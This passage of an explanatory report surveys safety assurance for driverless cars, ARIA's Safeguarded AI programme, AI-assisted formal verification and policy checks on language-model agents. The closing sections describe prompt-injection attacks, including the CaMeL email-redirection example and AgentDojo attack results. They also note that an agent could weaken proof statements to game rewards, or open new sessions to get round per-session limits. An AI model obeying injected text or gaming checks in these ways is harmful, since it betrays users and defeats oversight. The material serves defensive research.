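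A front car can stop almost instantly if it hits a parked truck. With a gap of 40.4 m, the rear car in the example would then hit the wreck at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h, despite having followed the rule. To avoid this, it would have to keep a gap of 65.4 m, which is more than three seconds of driving, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. No car can avoid every collision caused by others, since even a parked car can be hit. These points justify the limits of the theorem, but passengers can be hurt whoever is to blame, so tests such as Waymo's comparison with NIEON are needed for these cases.

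The choice of limits is also open to dispute. If the developer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls from 40.4 m to 32.0 m. The car fits into traffic more easily, but the theorem no longer covers a driver who brakes at 8 m/s². The RSS formula does at least make the choice visible, so a regulator can argue about a specific number. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such models should state but does not set their values.

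Perception is harder to deal with. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is actually 18 m/s, that car can stop in 20.25 m instead of 25 m, so the required gap grows to 45.1 m. Engineers can add a margin for errors of this size, but not for a car the sensors miss altogether.

The theorem is also limited to two cars in one lane. RSS has further rules for lateral distance, right of way and poor visibility, but each kind of traffic situation needs its own condition and proof. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) tries to make this manageable by modelling many variations step by step. The proofs also assume that other road users follow certain principles, which drivers often fail to do. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) combines formal verification of RSS with testing, which helps connect the rule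 to working software.

### Crash rates on public roads

Crash records measure the whole system, including its perception and the behaviour of the drivers around it. The most independent recent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) report the results. Waymo also publishes its own figures, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims.

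| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | About 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years | 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles against 4.06, or 68% fewer |
| Waymo, data to June 2026 | Over 270 million | Average human crash rates in the same areas | 82% fewer crashes with injuries; 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
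| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for injury |
| The same study | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer claims for property damage; 90% fewer for injury |

The last comparison makes it less likely that Waymo does well merely because its cars are new. The lower percentage in the IIHS study doesn't contradict Waymo's, since the IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin, where it was only beginning driverless operation.

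*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. RSS's following-distance rule is irrelevant to most such crashes, so no one could have predicted this benefit from a proof of that rule.

Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not carry over to other places. The most serious crashes are also rare, which makes the reduction in them hard to measure precisely. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still strong evidence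 of an improvement. Deaths are even rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers, so 270 million miles are too few to establish whether the cars reduce deaths.

Unlike RSS, crash data can reveal hazards that no engineer listed and show whether people are safer. But the data are available only after the cars have driven, and they describe older software in particular cities. A proof can cover every combination of speeds before the first journey, including some that the fleet might not meet in a billion miles. Favarò and colleagues therefore want developers to predict safety before a release and then check the prediction against the road record.

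### Outside audits and the Cruise crash

Company boards approve the safety cases, so outsiders need another reason to trust them. The German certification company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's safety-case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. They also spent several days observing the staff who advise the cars remotely. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows its process, but it did not establish that the cars are safe enough, and the public account of it comes from Waymo.

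TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system, and an external advisory board reviews the company's work (FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*).

The best-documented failure of a driverless-car company's safety argument happened at Cruise, then owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

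Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. The defeater for this reasoning was that someone might be under the car. Cruise acknowledged in its November 2023 recall notice that the car should have stayed where it was, and it changed the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Less than seven months before the crash, UL 4600 had been updated to include requirements on how vehicles behave after an incident.

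The other driver was largely responsible for the first impact, and the robotaxi for the dragging. A proof about following distance would not have helped, because it does not cover what the car does after a collision. Crash statistics would have helped little more, because they usually count a collision once and do not record what the car did next.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete reports. Cruise failed partly on the claim in Aurora's fifth branch, that the company itself is trustworthy, so that claim is more than public relations.

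### Where the law requires a safety case

In the United States, the companies adopted safety cases mostly voluntarily. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. Aurora's 2025 report is a voluntary self-assessment of a kind that the federal road-safety agency encourages. FleetOwner reports that Aurora closed its safety case and briefed federal and state agencies before the launch in Texas. Aurora did not need any agency to accept the case. By July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)).

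The European Union requires approval before sale. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer must document that its automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk, which is in substance a safety case. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that the regulation deals with opaque software by limiting the operating conditions, testing the whole system in chosen scenarios, and monitoring vehicles after sale. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public become subjects in an extended experiment. Waymo describes much the same practice more favourably, as "continuous confidence growth".

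Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving, so the crash comparisons above would not be enough by themselves. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. Under a government code of practice, organisations running trials should already write a safety case and publish a shortened version, but the code is not itself law.

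The full system is not yet in force, and the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. The Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide authorisation and monitoring, was still a draft in September 2026. It covers traffic rules, hazards, weather, predictable behaviour, operating limits and the protection of vulnerable road users. The transport-technology industry association ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

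Driverless taxi services also need a permit and the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) considered criteria for that consent, including road danger, accessibility, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services. An operator in London may therefore need evidence on much more than collisions.

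## The Safeguarded AI programme and the attempt at quantitative guarantees

A theorem such as the following-distance rule covers only a small part of driving. Some researchers want to go further and prove a numerical limit on the harm an AI system can cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

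- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof certificate that other people can check.

The result is either a proof that the harm cannot happen in the model or an upper bound on its probability. The verifier examines what the AI proposes to do, so nobody has to understand how the AI works inside.

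The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas.

### A gatekeeper on a power grid

Suppose an AI plans a region's electricity supply for the next hour, and a gatekeeper decides whether each plan reaches the grid. The world model contains three statements:

- Demand will be at most 1,050 MW and the wind farms will supply at least 240 MW. The chance that either limit fails is at most 2 in 10,000.
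- A battery can supply 100 MW for the whole hour.
- The chance that the gas plant or the battery breaks down is at most 3 in 10,000.

The specification allows at most a 10 in 10,000 chance that customers lose power.

1. The AI proposes 700 MW of gas. In the worst case within the limits, supply is 700 + 240 + 100 = 1,040 MW, which is 10 MW too little. The model does not give the probability of this case, so the verifier cannot show that the risk is low enough. The gatekeeper refuses the plan.
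2. The AI raises the gas to 720 MW. The worst case is now 1,060 MW, which is enough. Customers lose power only if a limit fails or equipment breaks down, so the risk is at most 2 + 3 = 5 in 10,000. The gatekeeper passes the plan.
3. A storm approaches, and the model's limit on breakdowns rises to 9 in 10,000. The bound for the same plan is now 11 in 10,000, and the gatekeeper refuses it.

Adding the probabilities is valid even if one storm causes several failures.

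If the AI's plan is refused, the operator still needs a plan. When the standby plan carries a risk of 40 in 10,000 and the AI's plan carries less, the refusal makes a blackout more likely. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. These are harder to verify, because the verifier needs a lower bound on the risk of doing nothing as well as an upper bound on the risk of the plan.

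Hourly bounds are also of little use over long periods. Adding 5 in 10,000 for each of the 8,760 hours in a year gives a bound of 4.38, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The supermartingale, one of the certificates that Ammann lists, can avoid this problem. It assigns a number V to every state of the system. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every blackout state, and its average after the next step is never higher than its present value. The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the value of V at the start.

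For example, suppose the grid's spare capacity is n units. Each hour it rises by one unit with probability ⅔ or falls by one with probability ⅓, and a blackout occurs at zero. Let V = (½)ⁿ. Its average after one hour is

⅔ × (½)ⁿ⁺¹ + ⅓ × (½)ⁿ⁻¹ = (½)ⁿ,

so V does not rise on average. From 10 units, the chance of ever having a blackout is therefore at most (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Finding such a function for a real grid would be very hard, but checking one only requires considering one step at a time. Ammann proposes training neural networks to find certificates and using a small, trusted program to check them. If V is a large network, the check is subject to the limits on neural network verification described earlier.

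### Why ARIA changed the programme

In its original plan, published in early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped this would build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The programme had three strands: tools, machine learning and applications. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the machine-learning strand would have given £18 million to one non-profit. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled the strand. The applications strand was meant to put gatekeepers into areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

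The changes began in late 2025, when ARIA moved away from the machine-learning strand. It later dropped a planned second call for projects on applications that combine software with physical processes, but let the existing projects finish. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. David Dalrymple, who had launched the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann became its director.

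ARIA moved the £18 million into verification tools that any capable model could use, because general-purpose AI had improved faster than it expected. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that this progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper was meant to offer such AI more safely than a general chat service would. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

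The programme puts cybersecurity first because AI is making attacks easier. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox in two weeks, and a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system.

The pivot changes the purpose of the guarantees. A gatekeeper would have limited the actions of a powerful AI, whereas the new projects protect ordinary software from attackers who may be using one. Ammann's thesis still includes physical systems as a later goal, some of them with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. But a company could adopt everything the cybersecurity projects produce without restricting its own AI.

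ARIA opened the £20 million call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. An independent red team, with £2 million to £3 million in funding, tries to break what they build. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so it doesn't have to spend its week of attacks learning how the software works.

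The first cycle was due to start on 1 September. In early December, ARIA had not yet announced the successful applicants and was accepting further blue-team proposals on a rolling basis. Outsiders therefore have no results to judge the new approach by. The theory work is further along. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some projects as closed and others as active, including one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

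### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS helicopter

ARIA's main precedents are an operating-system kernel and a helicopter. A kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory and devices. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the C code of seL4, a small kernel, does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proof rules out many common security flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

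The proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. About 600 of the 9,300 lines are assembly code, which the original proof assumed to be correct. It also assumed that the compiler and hardware worked properly. CompCert, a verified C compiler, removes the assumption about the compiler for programs that use it. Its proof took six person-years and about 100,000 lines.

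The American defence research agency DARPA tested these methods on vehicles between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert red teams could not break the programme's verified flight-control software, including the software for a manned helicopter.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked on the helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer to isolate the critical software from everything else. The red team received full control of a non-critical part of that computer, a Linux system that ran the camera, but could not break out of it. In a 2017 flight test with a safety pilot on board, attacks from the camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems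 but did not affect safe flight.

Most of the helicopter's code had no proof, but the engineers proved the property that the security argument depended on, that a compromised component could not interfere with the others. The red team could look for attacks that the specification had left out, though its failure to find any does not mean that none exist. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, set up HACMS, which helps explain the agency's confidence in the method.

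### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so finding them is a good task for an AI that makes mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann expected this to make verification much cheaper.

In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Progress since then has been fast. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, but mathematicians expected it to take years to write a proof that a computer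 could check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote one in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher.

The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned the fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude proved that, for 239 entry points, no input smaller than 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed check. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

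The security company Zellic began a similar project in mid-September, using AI models guided by experts. By the end of October it had a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that this was difficult because the proof has to cover everything the program runs before its own code starts, including a function that compares two pieces of text. Zellic had to verify a version of that function with 316 instructions, compared with 14 in a simple version for the RISC-V processors that Anthropic modelled.

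| What the proof establishes | Who wrote it | Effort | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's C code meets its full specification | Human experts | About 27 person-years | About 200,000 lines |
| CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles | Human experts | About 6 person-years | About 100,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days | 13 million lines |
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries do not crash | Claude | A few weeks | About 180 million lines |

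The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because "does not crash" is a much weaker property than full correctness. A library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy it. But no team of people could have written 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

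As proof search gets easier, flaws in the proof checkers matter more. ARIA warns that AI will "relentlessly" find any flaw that lets a false proof through, and it lists verifying the proof checkers themselves among the projects it would fund.

### The difficulty moves to the specification

However easy it becomes to produce proofs, someone still has to decide whether each theorem is the right one to prove. This was simple for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line, and software compared it with the version in Mathlib, the main library of computer-checked mathematics. It is harder for most software, which has no agreed statement of what it should do.

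*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of a specification error that can go unnoticed. An AI had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

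In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. An AI rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken statements until it can prove them.

The model of the program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, it largely reproduced the appendix of the research paper on which Etcd is based. The result passed every check but bore little resemblance to the real code. Across frontier AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the software.

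Anthropic and Zellic avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled programs, but they still needed a model of the computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the Anthropic proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Most people run these libraries on other processors. Zellic's proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. Its theorem also does not rule out a crash before the program reaches its own code.

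These assumptions are explicit, so a safety case can list them and require evidence for them. Finding that evidence takes more work as the number of proofs grows, and AI has done much less to speed it up. Ammann acknowledges that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops tools that help people inspect them, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

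### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the best-known case against guaranteed safe AI. Dickson accepts that formal verification can work for software, but argues that it will not produce strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and only measurement can show that the symbols describe a real object, so the guarantee is no stronger than the measurements behind it.

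Small errors in a model can matter a great deal. If capacity in the spare-capacity example above really rises with probability 0.6 instead of ⅔, the chance of an eventual blackout becomes (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%. That is about 18 times the proven limit, yet the certificate would still pass every check.

Electricity grids are also among the easier cases, since engineers have modelled them for decades. The dangers that worry people most about advanced AI involve biology and human behaviour. To prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces anything harmful, for example, the verifier would need a model of what any possible sequence could do inside a human body. Nobody has such a model, and more computing power would not supply the missing biological measurements.

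Harm is also hard to define. A grid plan could meet the blackout limit while cutting off the same poor district every time supply ran short. An engineer could add a rule about fairness, but would first have to think of the problem. For an AI that can act in many different ways, no one can be sure that the list of rules is complete. Dickson also doubts that certificates for physical systems are easily portable, because someone has to inspect the actual machine to confirm that it matches the model, and keep inspecting it as parts wear out or people tamper with it.

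The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a proof about the limits of AI guarantees that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Results of this kind usually show that no single method can settle every case. They do not rule out proofs about particular systems, as seL4 demonstrates, so Dickson's objection is more serious for ARIA.

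Proponents have a good reply to part of this objection. A world model only has to include the real outcome among those it allows, not predict which one will happen. The grid model, for example, gave a range for wind power instead of a forecast. ARIA's theory projects aim for models of this kind, which include more possibilities than the real system has. Ammann also wants runtime monitors to compare observations with the model, so that if wind power dropped below 240 MW, an operator would know and could switch to a safer plan.

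However, if a cautious model allows too many possibilities, the gatekeeper will refuse nearly everything, just as a shield with large sets of possible positions left the taxiing aircraft stuck. Monitoring helps only if the operator has time to react, as a power company does when it can start another generator. It doesn't help once a pathogen has been released, because no one can recall it.

Another reply is to prove something easier. The DNA machine could make only sequences from an approved list, and engineers could prove that its software never accepts anything else. This guarantee would be useful, but it would leave the biological question to the people who write the list and would block legitimate research on new sequences.

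ARIA's strongest answer is its choice of cybersecurity. It restricts its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. Engineers can, in principle, describe the possible behaviour of code completely, so Dickson's objection has much less force there. ARIA excludes attacks that deceive people, exploit bad configuration, tamper with suppliers or use physical signals such as a chip's power consumption. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and the rest would need other defences.

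On present evidence, Dickson is right about the broadest version of the proposal. Nobody has produced a credible quantitative guarantee for a general-purpose AI acting freely in the world, and ARIA no longer makes that its immediate goal. Guarantees for narrower physical systems remain plausible where engineers already have well-tested models and the operator has a safe fallback.

### A verified component in someone else's safety case

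ARIA expects other organisations to rely on the proofs its teams produce. Ammann gives the example of a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case. To do so, the regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

Suppose a water company lets its engineers log in to pumping stations remotely. One of the example targets in ARIA's call is a verified version of SSH, the standard software for such logins. The vendor has proved that nobody can log in without an authorised key. The water company could use the proof in its safety case, but it would need evidence for several other claims:

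| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The proof applies to the installed software | A cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file, and a certificate the company can check itself |
| The specification rules out the attacks that matter | The published specification and threat model, reviewed by people who know the pumping stations |
| The unverified parts are dependable | A list of them, such as the processor and the operating system, with evidence for each |
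| The software resists attacks in practice | The red team's report |
| Only the right people have keys | The company's own procedures for issuing and cancelling keys |

ARIA's funding conditions support several of these claims. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, and state their threat models and remaining assumptions. ARIA judges each project on the strength of its whole assurance case, and the red team must attack that case as well as the code. The water company remains responsible for the last claim, because the theorem does not protect against a former employee whose key still works.

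Some vendors will not want to reveal their code. Ammann suggests that methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could let a regulator check a certificate without seeing the product. The regulator would still need to read the specification, since a hidden specification could be as empty as the one about 3ˣ = 5.

When a proof gives a probability, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The grid example used a limit of 10 in 10,000 per hour, but the mathematics does not determine what the limit should be. Ammann wants the people affected by a system to have a say in such limits, and ARIA has sought economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how this could work.

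## Language-model agents whose actions are checked against a formal policy

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or refunding a customer, and software tools carry them out. Nobody can verify the model, but it can affect the outside world only through its tools, so engineers can instead check every tool call before it runs. They write a policy in a formal language that defines the permitted calls, and ordinary code, which they can verify, blocks the rest. This approach is similar to ARIA's gatekeeper but less ambitious, since it needs an exact description of the tools and no mathematical model of the world around them.

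Most of this work aims to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. The model may follow them because the user's request and the attacker's text reach it as one stream of tokens. Developers can train models to resist such attacks, or filter the text before the model reads it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects that a defence that works 99% of the time is a failure in security, since attackers will look for the other 1%.

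### CaMeL and an email to Bob

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with another one.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address, extract the document's name, fetch the document, send it to the address.
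2. An interpreter (the software that runs the program) fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, because other people can edit them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. The interpreter labels both as untrusted, because they came from the notes.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy. The recipient must be a known address, such as one in the user's contacts. The attacker's address is not, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

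The planning model never sees the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to the program, such as forwarding the whole inbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The notes can still affect which branch of the program runs, if the planner wrote more than one.

Control-flow integrity alone would not have stopped this attack, because the program already contains a step that sends a document and the attacker only changes where it goes. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, without labels, and credits CaMeL's developers with finding and fixing the flaw.

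### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for attackers, in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two models, three times per task:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | 67% (GPT-5.2), 71% (MiMo-v2.5) | 5 of 622 finished runs |
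| Policy checks on | 37.5% with each model | 0 of 588 finished runs |

The policy checks stopped a few attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The benchmark probably understates their value, though. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the planner would have no reason to include, so keeping the planner away from untrusted data is usually enough to stop the attack. A real attacker could concentrate on attacks like those in the other 47.

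The tasks fail because a strict policy can't distinguish a legitimate use of untrusted data from an attack. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. If the file is a bill, the account number in it is untrusted even when it is correct.

Planning in advance can lower agents' success rates even when no policies are enforced. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Success rates fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, and the agent could not add a step when a result showed that one was needed.

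Garby and colleagues built an agent that always runs with its checks on and recovered many of the lost tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Its planner can declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the account number in the bill the user wants to pay. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

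CaMeL's labels are also not completely reliable. Garby and colleagues point out that its tracking has not been proved sound and misses some indirect dependencies between values. They built their agent in a new programming language, LLMbda, and proved its tracking sound in Lean. They proved that if two runs differ only in secret data, an outsider sees the same outputs with the same probabilities, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that the model writes during a run and applies to the actual interpreter that calls the model.

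Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL, because text that one agent handles as data can reach the next as an instruction. They passed data between agents through a separate channel that the planners can't read, which reduced successful attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo from 0.2% to zero. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes a related approach, with policies that can trace an action's origins across several agents.

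### Proving that the policy does its job

The enforcing code carries out whatever policy it receives, so engineers may also want a proof about the policy itself. For example, the email assistant's policy permits a call that emails a file only if the recipient is on the assistant's list of known addresses. The engineers want to prove that no file ever goes to an address outside the original list.

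The policy is too weak if the assistant can add contacts, because it could add a stranger in one permitted call and send the file in the next. Suppose the engineers forbid the assistant from changing K. The property holds before the first call because the assistant has sent no files. If it holds after n calls, it also holds after n + 1, because the next call either emails no file or emails one to an address in K, which is still the original list. The property therefore holds for sequences of any length.

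*Tether* (2026) automates such proofs. Its safety theorem has the form

Safe = ∀a: ¬Bad(exec(S₀, a)),

where S₀ is the starting state, a is any sequence of actions, and exec(S₀, a) is the state after the policy has allowed or blocked each action in turn. A language model either writes a proof for Lean to check or proposes a counterexample. Reasoning about whole sequences remains fairly unusual. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and classed only 14 as mainly about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

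Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy too. A user might ask that an agent never email anyone outside the company. VeriGuard then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a policy function in Python, along with exact conditions that the function must meet. One condition might be that if the function returns "allow", every address on its list belongs to the company.
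2. The system asks the user about ambiguities in the request, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and corrects the function until it passes.
3. Nagini, a program verifier, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every possible input. If the proof fails, the language model tries again.
4. When the agent is about to act, another call to a language model extracts the list of addresses from the agent's text, and the policy function decides.

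VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate from 52% to zero and raised the task completion rate from 42% to 63% on Agent Security Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The proof contributed little to these results, since attacks had already fallen to zero before the team added the verification step. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40% of the tasks. A proof is useful mainly for inputs outside the benchmark.

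The proof also covers only the function. If the extraction step misses a recipient, the function checks an incomplete list and correctly returns "allow". An example in VeriGuard's own instructions shows how extraction could go wrong. The text names one recipient only as "Dona Jhonson", but the expected output is dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm that the conditions match the user's intent.

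*LEANGUARD* (2026) provides some evidence that enforcing a policy need not make agents fail many more tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. Task success did not change significantly when the guard told the agent which rule it had broken and gave it a hint. These policies contain business rules, which an agent can often satisfy by doing the task another way, but an agent that needs an account number from an untrusted file may have no alternative if the policy forbids using it.

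### Amazon's policy engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a commercial version of this kind of policy check generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. AWS advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor (*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*).

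Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. Suppose one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The gateway blocks a $600 refund because nothing permits it. It also blocks a $300 refund on a 100-day-old order, because the second rule overrides the first. Cedar has no loops, so the check always finishes, and the same request always gets the same decision.

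Customers can describe their rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. Software then turns the Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and searches for mistakes. It can prove, for example, that a rule never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an engineer adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but newly permits an order for 73 limited-edition items. However, the software cannot detect that someone wrote $500 when the company meant $50.

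Ordinary Cedar rules depend only on the current request. Rules in Dogwood, a newer language, can also depend on earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of permitting a share sale only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour. These rules apply within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. Each new session starts a new count, so an agent that can open sessions freely can get around a limit of three transfers per session.

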